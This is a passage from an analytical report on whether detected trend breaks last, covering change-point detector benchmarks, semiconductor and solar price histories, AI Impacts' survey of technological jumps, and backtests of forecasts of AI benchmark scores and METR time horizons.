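At default settings, only four detectors scored higher than a method that never reports a break, and none of those differences was statistically significant. A second score, which measures how well the segments between breaks overlap with the annotators' segments, led to the same conclusion.

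The scoring rule partly explains why reporting no breaks scored so well. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers counted the start of every series as a break that all methods find. In a series with one real break, a method that reports nothing therefore gets a precision of 100%, a hit rate of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. The low scores of many detectors are still informative, because they mostly reflect false alarms.

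Two other choices favoured the detectors. An alarm counted as false only if none of the five annotators had marked a break nearby. The researchers also chose series mainly for "interesting behavior that might include an abrupt change", so real breaks were probably more common than in ordinary series, where a larger share of alarms would be false.

With the best settings, several detectors scored nearly as well as the annotators, whose median F1 against one another was about 0.9. The methods can therefore find the breaks that people see, but users have no reliable way to choose the right settings beforehand. Simple methods also performed well compared with complicated ones. Bayesian online detection, which updates the probability of a recent break with each new value, ranked best on average after tuning, although this version assumes a constant mean between breaks.

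### Newer benchmarks and the missing technology test

Larger benchmarks from 2026 also find that settings matter more than the choice among the leading methods. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 algorithms on 592 series, mostly from sensors on people and machines. PELT, binary segmentation and a method that merges neighbouring segments shared the best average rank. With poor settings, each could do worse than a reference method that places a single break.

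These three methods worked best with a penalty of about eight times the usual BIC value. One likely reason is that neighbouring sensor readings are strongly correlated, which makes the usual penalty too lenient. This setting does not suit short technology series, because by the BIC formula above, a break in a 34-year record would have to remove 92% of the squared deviations to be detected.

Software performance tests are closer to technology data because they track how fast successive versions of a program run. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors on such series from MongoDB, SAP and Oracle. The average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 72% to 92%. Binary segmentation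 again did best overall.

It is often unclear which breaks are real. Five experts examined each series. Across all the series, they marked 5,815 distinct breaks, but all five agreed on only 618. A detector's hit rate therefore depends heavily on how many experts must agree before a break counts.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses a detector in its daily work that compares performance measurements before and after each software change. It raises an alert only if the *t* statistic is above 7, far stricter than the usual threshold of about 2, and the measurement changes by more than 2%. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, examined a year of these alerts. Engineers had rejected 12.5% of the alert groups as false and had not settled another 31%, so 18% of the settled groups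 were false. Engineers had also added alerts by hand to 6.8% of the groups, which gives a lower bound on how often the system missed a change.

Besbes and colleagues then tested 25 alternative methods on 174 series that Mozilla engineers had annotated. Methods that analyzed the whole series in retrospect found more of the real changes but had much lower precision. Combining several methods by vote improved the F1 score by 11%.

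No published study appears to have scored break detectors on technology cost or performance curves. The software results are a poor substitute because those series mostly fluctuate around a steady level and have many more observations. Costa and colleagues excluded series with fewer than 50 values, citing evidence that detectors do worse with fewer than 30. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test, only six have at least 30 yearly values, and only milk has 50.

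## Did trend breaks found in computing and energy technologies last?

The best-documented trend break is the faster fall in computer chip prices after 1994. It was statistically significant, but about three quarters of the acceleration had disappeared by 2001–04. Part of the acceleration came from faster miniaturisation, which lasted until at least 2005. Other breaks came from profit margins or from how statisticians measured prices, and noise alone would make most detected breaks shrink.

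### Chip prices after 1994

In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008) searched for breaks in quality-adjusted American price indexes, which track the price of a given amount of performance. They tested changes in the logarithm of the price, to avoid false breaks from random walks, and used Bai and Perron's thresholds. The table gives the yearly fall in price.

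| Series | Before | Fast years | Afterwards | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 22.5% (1975–94) | about 45% (1994–2001) | 28% (2001–04) | 22% |
| Microprocessors | 30% (1988–94) | 63% (1994–2001) | 40% (2001–04) | 24% |
| DRAM | 15% (1990–95) | 54% (1995–2001) | roughly the pace before 1995 (2001–04) | about zero |

The last column compares the rates on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 30% a year is a drift of ln 0.70, or −0.36. For microprocessors, the drift went from −0.36 to −0.99 and then to −0.51, so the share of the acceleration that lasted was (0.51 − 0.36)/(0.99 − 0.36), or 24%. The DRAM result is even weaker against a longer baseline, because prices had fallen by about 28% a year over the two decades before 1994, which is faster than they fell after 2001.

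The evidence for the breaks was strongest for microprocessors, with breaks in the second quarter of 1994 and the last quarter of 2001, both significant at the 5% level. For DRAM, the first break was significant at the 5% level and the second only at the 10% level. For all chips together, the test detected one break in 1995, significant only at the 10% level, and did not detect the later slowdown. That index is annual, so only three values were available after 2001.

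A significant result means that chance alone is unlikely to explain seven years of faster price falls, not that the faster pace will continue. Explanations for the faster pace came out just as it was ending. In 2001, the economist Dale Jorgenson attributed it to shorter development cycles in the chip industry. A speaker in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) suggested that the number of devices on a chip might now quadruple every two years instead of every three, which would cut costs by 50% a year. A contributor to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) correctly argued that the price declines of the late 1990s were unlikely to persist, but by then prices had been falling more slowly for more than two years.

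### How much of the acceleration came from technology

A chip's price can fall because it costs less to make or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Aizcorbe and colleagues separated the two with an identity:

$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{price}}{\text{cost}} \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}}$$

The first factor on the right is the markup, estimated from the accounts of Intel, the largest maker of microprocessors, and Micron, the largest American maker of DRAM.

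A shrinking markup can speed up price declines only for a while. If a firm sells chips at twice their cost and competition gradually forces it to sell at cost, its prices halve without any technical progress. If the halving takes seven years, it adds 0.10 a year to the rate of decline. The extra decline then stops because no markup is left to cut. If profits recover, prices fall more slowly than costs for some years.

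Micron's markup rose in the early 1990s and fell between 1995 and 2001, and this swing accounts for most of the faster decline in DRAM prices. The markup's recovery after 2001 accounts for a large part of the later slowdown in that decline. Costs also fell nearly twice as fast in 1995–2001 as in the five years before.

Intel's case is less clear. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. In the later study, the explanation for why prices then fell more slowly depends heavily on the estimated break date. The main reason is the recovery of Intel's markup from an unusually low level in 2001 if the fast period ends that year, but slower cost reduction if it ends in 2000.

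Transistor prices explain only about a quarter of the acceleration in microprocessor prices. The rest is a residual, which Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute partly to better chip designs, such as built-in memory for frequently used data, and partly to buyers willing to pay more for speed.

To see whether the technology itself had changed pace, they looked at how long the industry took to shrink the smallest chip features by 30%. Shrinking both length and width by 30% roughly halves the area, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space. This took three years on average from 1969 to 1993 and two years from 1993 to 2005. Miniaturisation sped up by about 50% and kept its new pace for over a decade. The average rate of change in microprocessor prices nearly tripled over the same break.

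The 2001 slowdown does not appear in these data. Intel's figures for its most advanced chips show production cost per transistor falling by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no change around 2001. Unlike the broader cost estimates, these figures are not affected by research spending or shifts towards cheaper or more expensive products. Aizcorbe and colleagues concluded that the acceleration was real but smaller than prices suggested, and that technical progress did not slow in 2001. Someone using prices to measure technology would therefore have overstated the first break and reported a second that did not occur.

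The date of the real break is still uncertain. The industry's technology roadmap first placed it in the mid-1990s, but the 2005 edition moved it to 1998. Judged by when new manufacturing processes came into use, the break came in 1993 or 1994. An alarm in 1996 would therefore have been two or three years late by the process dates but two years early by the 2005 roadmap, and anyone scoring detection delay would have to choose between them.

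### A slowdown created by a price index

Official American statistics later showed a much sharper slowdown. According to *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, the official price index for microprocessors fell by 48% a year in 2000–04, 29% in 2004–08 and 8% in 2008–13. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that one of the fastest price declines in any industry had almost stopped.

In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) traced most of the apparent slowdown in price declines to the official price index. They built a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for performance. According to an early version of the paper, this index stayed close to the official one until 2004 but fell by 43% a year in 2008–13. On a logarithmic scale, the official figures imply that the annual price decline slowed from 0.65 to 0.08. With the hedonic figure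 for the later period, it slowed only to 0.56, so about five sixths of the slowdown disappears. The gap is just as large in the published version, where the hedonic index fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013 and the official index by 6%.

Byrne and colleagues reproduced the official trend with an index that used only Intel's posted prices and compared each chip with itself from one period to the next. Such a matched-model index can miss progress. If a new chip offers twice the performance of an old one at the same price, and the old chip's posted price doesn't change, the index shows no fall even though performance has become cheaper.

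The two studies together suggest that about a third of the 1994 acceleration in microprocessor price declines, from 30% to 63% a year, remained more than a decade later, if prices were still falling by 43% a year in 2008–13. This figure is rough because the studies built their indexes differently. A backtest using the official index would instead have found a severe slowdown, with prices falling much more slowly than before the break.

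Long-run manufacturing costs also make the fall in chip prices in the late 1990s look exceptional. *Measuring Moore's Law* puts the average decline in the cost of manufacturing a transistor at 20% to 30% a year, which is much closer to the rate at which chip prices fell before 1994 than to the rate in the seven years after.

### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

Solar module prices plateaued in the early 2000s but began falling again within a few years. Farmer and Lafond found that prices fell by about 10% a year on average between 1980 and 2013, including the plateau, so they must have fallen faster in other years. Way and colleagues showed that the cost of complete solar power systems fell even faster than this average after 2010.

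Solar power also had an earlier slowdown that lasted longer. The price of a watt of solar capacity, in 2013 dollars, fell by a factor of about 2,330, from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. If it fell by an average of 10% a year over the 33 years from 1980, it must have fallen by 16% to 17% a year before that. But the earlier rate depends on the price in a single year, 1956, when solar cells were a speciality product whose only prospective practical use was powering satellites. Prices of such products often fall quickly at first, and the later slowdown may only reflect the move to an ordinary market.

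Coal is a useful comparison because its price has no long-run trend. Over about 150 years, its highest price was roughly three times its lowest, and after inflation coal recently cost about what it did in 1890. A steady rise of 5% a year would cover that range in about 22 years. Many stretches of the record must therefore have looked like new trends that later stopped or reversed. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish the series from a random walk with no drift, so chance could have produced these stretches without any change in the underlying trend.

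Forecasters can be as wrong in expecting a new trend to reverse as in expecting it to continue. The cost of American nuclear power rose by a factor of two or three, and according to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of that cost were consistently too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

### AI Impacts' survey of jumps

A larger collection of abrupt changes comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and book production. It measures how far each new record was ahead of schedule:

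$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since last value}$$

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the size of the trend break is 95 years.

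AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. It called a jump "robust" when a researcher judged that the new value clearly departed from an established trend.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust | Robust and at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

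One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps come from 63 events, and the 14 in the last column come from ten. Those ten events include the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The two AI-related series, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

AI Impacts (2019) found a large robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. That share is closer to an upper limit than to an average for ordinary technologies, because the group deliberately favoured likely jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions from social media, a bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, and had not finished with about fifty of them. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had a big discontinuity. For comparison, it assumes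 that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher extends. British warships grew by larger and larger steps between 1637 and 1876, and AI Impacts counted 17 jumps in two measures of their size when it assumed linear or exponential growth. All 17 disappear with a curve that accelerates towards a limit date. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating one.

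### Growth after a jump

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, checked whether such jumps coincided with changes in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

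Someone who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps coincide with a change in growth rate. Twenty trends had a jump of at least ten years. If all 14 coincidences belong to these trends, 70% of trends with a jump also had a change in growth rate at the same time as one. However, many of these trends had several jumps. Of the 88 jumps, only 14 (16%) are certain to have coincided with a change in growth rate, and the true share could be anywhere above that.

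The measuring method creates part of the link. In the example above, the technology might have risen from 600 to 800 through a sudden leap in the fifth year, or it might have started gaining 40 units a year just after the last record. With no data in between, the method records a 95-year jump in either case. It will therefore often count a change of slope as a jump when a series has long gaps.

Some of the new rates did last for a long time.

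| Series | Earlier rate | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | About 0.5% a year | 90% a year on average, over 65 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Flight airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

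Book production changed pace shortly after the invention of the printing press, and the series runs until 1800, so the faster doubling covers about three centuries. The increase in light intensity began around 1943 and continued with lasers. The other three rates are much weaker evidence of persistence, because a single average can hide a short burst. The highest superconducting temperature rose from just over 90 kelvin in 1987 to about 125 kelvin in 1988. At the average rate of 5.7 kelvin a year, that rise would have taken about six years, so later progress must have been slower than the average. The land speed record could not have kept rising at 164 mph a year for long either, since a decade at that rate would have added more than twice the speed of sound. Grace notes that the fast periods were so short that no record was far from the average pace over the whole history.

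Other leaps were followed by long periods without further progress. The record height for a structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, or about a millimetre a year. The Egyptian pyramids then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, which is 1.3 metres a year. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. It took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month, and eight years passed before the next one.

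One reason for a lasting break is that a new technology with its own steady trend overtakes an old one. Suppose the best existing technology performs at 100 units and improves by 5% a year, while a newcomer starts at 1 unit and improves by 40%. The newcomer catches up when

$$100 \times 1.05^t = 1.40^t, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1.40/1.05)} = 16 \text{ years}$$

The record then starts to improve by 40% a year instead of 5%, although neither technology has changed pace. A forecaster could have predicted the date of the break and the new slope by tracking the newcomer, but would need years to recognise the break from the record alone. Grace describes intercontinental missiles this way. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, but rockets could not cross an ocean until they reached a minimum speed, so the transatlantic record jumped when they did. A break of this kind lasts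 as long as the newcomer's own trend, and the *Great Eastern* was not part of such a trend.

### Why detected breaks shrink

Even if margins were constant and price indexes accurate, detected breaks would shrink on average as new data came in, because observers notice the breaks that look large. A measured change in slope, *d*, is the sum of the true change, *δ*, and noise, *e*. The measured change is most likely to be large when the noise points in the same direction as the true change, and new data will not repeat that noise.

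If true changes and noise both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the average true change behind a measured change of size *d* is

$$E[\delta \mid d] = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_\delta^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, d$$

Here *σ_δ* is the standard deviation of the true changes and *σ_e* that of the noise. For solar modules, comparing one five-year average with the next gives noise of 0.12 a year. Assume that true changes between such periods have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is half the usual yearly decline. The expected share that is real is then

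$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.12^2} = \frac{0.0025}{0.0169} \approx 15\%$$

Suppose an observer measures a speed-up of 0.20 a year, just large enough to pass a 5% test. The expected true speed-up is only 0.03, and there is a 26% chance that the pace did not increase at all. This is compatible with passing the test, which is based only on how often noise alone would produce such a large change. The calculation also takes into account that true changes this large are very rare under the assumed distribution.

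The result depends heavily on the assumed size of true changes, as the table shows.

| Comparison | True changes | Noise | Expected real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, five-year averages | 0.05 | 0.12 | 15% |
| Solar modules, ten-year averages | 0.05 | 0.09 | 24% |
| Solar modules, larger true changes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 41% |
| Transistors, five-year averages | 0.25 | 0.19 | 63% |

Doubling the length of both periods raises the share only from 15% to 24%. The transistor row again assumes that a typical true change is half the usual yearly decline, which for transistors is larger than the noise.

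The formula assumes that every real change is permanent, so it can overstate how much of a measured change lasts. For example, the chip industry's shrinking margins made prices fall faster, but they could not do so indefinitely. Searching a long record for the break date also inflates the measured change, so an even smaller share of it is real.

A persistence score can understate this shrinkage if the old slope is measured over a period that was slow by chance. Suppose the underlying rate of progress is constant across three five-year periods, but chance makes the first slow and the second fast, so the test detects a break. If progress returns to its usual rate in the third period, about halfway between the other two, half the acceleration seems to have lasted. With the true changes and noise assumed for solar modules, this score would average nearly 60%, compared with a real share of 15%.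 A longer baseline reduces the problem. The baseline for all chips covers 19 years, but the one for microprocessors covers only six, so their persistence of 24% may be too high.

Replacing the assumed 0.05 with a measured value would require running one detector on many technologies and following up every alarm, including those that no lasting change followed. The cases described here cannot provide a general persistence rate, because an average over them would mostly reflect how they were chosen. Economists studied chip prices because the acceleration was striking, and AI Impacts collected its trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps.

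## How well have extrapolations of AI benchmarks done?

Over horizons of a few months, the better of the backtested forecasts of AI benchmark scores have missed by about 8 to 10 percentage points. Longer-range forecasts have been less reliable. A line fitted in September 2024 underpredicted the next year's progress. A curve published in February 2026 implied a ceiling for METR's time horizon, and a model released that month exceeded it.

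### One score history, two midpoints

Benchmark scores run from 0 to 100%, so steady progress in ability produces an S-curve over time:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sigma\big(k\,(t - t_0)\big)$$

Here *k* is the pace of progress and *t*₀ is the midpoint, the date when the score reaches 50%. While scores are still low, a forecaster has to estimate *k* from changes of one or two percentage points.

In an invented example, the best models score 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% on a 100-question benchmark at half-year intervals. The table compares these scores with two curves. One has a pace of 1.5 and its midpoint in year 3, and the other has a pace of 0.5 and its midpoint in year 7.

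| Year | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | | | |
| Midpoint in year 3 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Midpoint in year 7 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

With 100 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points for a score of 2% and 2.7 points for a score of 8%. Both curves pass within one standard error of all four scores, so a forecaster can't tell from the data whether the midpoint is 18 months or five and a half years away. One more year of data would be enough to distinguish the curves, because they reach 32% and 10% by year 2.5.

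A benchmark with more questions has less sampling noise, but the forecaster may still not know the highest achievable score. Faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, and early scores give almost no information about where the ceiling is. Even late scores can produce a wrong estimate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to benchmark histories from 2020 to 2025 and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its estimate for HumanEval, a programming test, was 104%, which no model can reach.

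A forecast made near the ceiling will look accurate whether or not progress has sped up. If the score is 95% and the pace is 1.5, a year of normal progress raises it to 98.8% and a year at double the pace raises it to 99.7%, a difference of less than one question on a 100-question benchmark. Starting from 50%, the same two paces would raise the score to 82% and 95%. Errors in percentage points tend to be small at both ends of the curve, so a low average error does not show that a method can predict when a score will start rising quickly.

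### Predicting scores from compute and from other scores

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the amount of computation used to train each model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Models master different tasks at different times, so the combined score climbs more gradually than the score on any one task. Ho and colleagues also cite Owen for the point that forecasting is especially hard in the flat early part of the curve, before scores rise steeply.

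Compute is a poor measure for comparing models from different developers, because some developers get more ability from the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a few underlying abilities instead. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models and estimated these abilities with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. They then fitted an S-curve to predict a model's score on a new task from these three abilities.

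One study fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and used them to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more. The predictions covered four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores on them seemed to jump without warning. The models' underlying abilities predicted these scores much better than compute did, often even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance.

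This test held out models by strength rather than release date, so its training data include Gemma 2B, from 2024, while its test set includes the much larger BLOOM, from 2022. A second test avoided using later models to predict earlier ones. In September 2024, Ruan and colleagues checked the formulas they had published that May on 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were again more accurate than those based on compute, although they were somewhat off for a mathematics test on which the models answered without reasoning step by step.

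That is good evidence that the relation between abilities and scores is stable, at least over four months. But the method can predict a new model's score only from its scores on other benchmarks, so it can't predict when such a model will appear. It also has trouble when scores on a benchmark are still flat. For a set of harder benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues had to choose cutoffs that kept enough models with non-trivial scores in the training data, and they excluded two benchmarks on which existing open models had made too little progress.

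*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a similar test that does take release dates into account. It predicts a new model's scores from those of older models plus a few of its own. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, using data from 23 to 34 older models, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 4 points with ten.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) again used compute to forecast scores, but they forecast the best attainable score instead of the average one. They divided thousands of open models into four periods ending in March 2025. For each period, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall below, then checked it against models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was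 within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant limit that ignored compute.

The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, a set of competition problems, where too many new models beat the limit. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, the old limits again mostly held, except in mathematics. They estimate that the best attainable MATH Lvl 5 score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the start and the end of their data. Training methods had improved so much that a forecast based on compute alone no longer worked.

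The four successes are less impressive than they sound because the main test covered only the next period and only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. The coverage score also barely penalises limits that are too high, since a curve far above every model would have an error of only two points. But Zhang and colleagues' second measure, which penalises distance from the curve, was stable on the same four benchmarks, which makes the result more convincing.

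### Forecasting from release dates

Developers rarely disclose how much compute their best models used, so Pimpale and colleagues also tried forecasting from release dates. They compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two methods used an S-curve to predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability, then converted it into a benchmark score. This measure was either PC-1, the first of Ruan and colleagues' combined abilities, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

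They sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window to predict each group after the first from all the earlier ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

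The two-step methods assume the same shape as the direct ones. If ability *z* rises in a straight line with the date *x*, and the score *y* is an S-curve in ability, then

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f) = \sigma\big(ec\,x + ed + f\big)$$

which is again an S-curve in the date. Any advantage has to come from the data used to fit it. Only the record-setting models determine the line, but all models help to determine the S-curve, so the forecaster has many more scores to work with.

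The ranking of the methods is uncertain, because each group contained few record-setting models and some test periods lasted only two months. None of the six methods was a forecast of no change, the minimum comparison that Hewamalage and colleagues recommend, so an error of 8 to 10 points doesn't show that extrapolation helped. On the invented benchmark with a pace of 1.5, a forecast of no change would be off by at most about 6 points over two months, even on the steepest part of the curve.

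Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three benchmarks where models act as agents, working through a task over many steps. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (computer security exercises) and RE-Bench (AI research tasks). The "simple" forecasts assume a basic set of tools and prompts, and the "optimised" ones assume the best publicly known set-up.

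| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Optimised set-up, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, and a survey forecast of 88% for the end of that year was also too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because most of their data predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

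The two SWE-bench forecasts differ by more than most of the errors in the backtest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Switching from the best public set-up to the simple one moved the expected date of a 90% score from March 2026 to January 2028. For RE-Bench, the 95% range for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost no outcome could have shown the forecast to be wrong.

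### A line fitted in September 2024

Combining many benchmarks on one scale avoids the ceiling of any single test, so a straight line becomes a reasonable forecast. Ho and colleagues tried this on their combined index, the forerunner of the ECI, by fitting a line to the record-setting models up to the start of September 2024 and extending it over the following year. Progress was faster than forecast.

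They call the underestimate slight, but its size depends on which growth rate the forecaster extends. The best model in their list before September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an estimated capability of 1.81. Extending 0.35 units a year, the rate they estimate for the period before spring 2024, gives 2.21 for the best model by August 2025. Extending 0.55 units a year, the average over all their data, gives 2.43. GPT-5 reached 2.65. The forecast therefore falls short by 15 months of progress at the slower rate and five months at the faster one. A forecaster in September 2024 could not have known the faster rate, because it is an average that includes the year being forecast.

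Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 as the forecast origin because it was "maximally pessimistic". OpenAI released its first reasoning model that month, and every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The result therefore shows what a trend forecast can miss when a new method arrives just after the forecast origin, but it is weak evidence of the usual error. In a strict backtest, the index would also be refitted using only the scores available in September 2024.

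### The plateau forecast

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the opposite case, that progress might soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest of them from November 2025:

$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

Here *h* is the time horizon and *γ* is its ceiling. The curve's estimated inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, is 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future.

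The inflection date implies a ceiling, because an S-curve of this kind levels off at exactly twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date, so doubling its time horizon gives a generous upper limit. GPT-5's time horizon was about 3.6 hours on METR's January 2026 scale, so the ceiling is at most about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeded that with about 12 hours, though it only matched the ceiling when METR left out the publicly available tasks. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over twice the implied ceiling.

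Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, h_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \gamma_2\, h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

The projection's inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Only models released after that date can test the plateau, and measuring them requires longer tasks than METR's suite had in May. The earlier part of the projection was already too low, as was METR's own trend line. A time horizon that starts at GPT-5's and doubles every 196 days would reach about 11.5 hours by July 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had matched that in February.

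The simple S-curve had looked convincing because its average squared error on past data was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the time horizons, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. On the original scale, a 10% error for a model with a three-hour time horizon is 18 minutes, while overestimating the first GPT-4's time horizon by a factor of two is an error of only 3.5 minutes. The newest models therefore largely determine the S-curve, and a few consecutive points can easily resemble the middle of an S.

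*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations of a simple program that discovers equations. Over 500 rounds, a curve with a ceiling fitted the results better than one without. But when the researchers fitted both curves to the first 100 rounds and predicted the rest, the curve without a ceiling was more accurate in all five runs.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of fits is unfair and that they tested nothing on held-out data. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and did not present the plateau as a rigorous forecast. The failure of the simple curve does not undermine their broader point that the same past data can support very different forecasts.

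### Human forecasts of the same benchmarks

People have erred in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI models did much better than participants expected on MMLU, MATH and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

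A later survey, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, did better over a shorter horizon. It asked respondents to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median forecasts about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of computer use. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects they judged the benchmark to be hard instead of extrapolating its past scores.

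The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, so some respondents had already seen a jump they would otherwise have missed. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

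On SWE-bench Verified, people's forecasts were too high, as was the trend line. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose by only 2.5 points.

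## Have the accelerations found in AI data lasted?

The acceleration that began in 2024 has lasted about two years so far in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. An earlier claim about the computing power used to train AI shrank by about half when researchers counted more systems. Claims of a further acceleration since late 2025 are too recent to judge.

### Training compute after 2012

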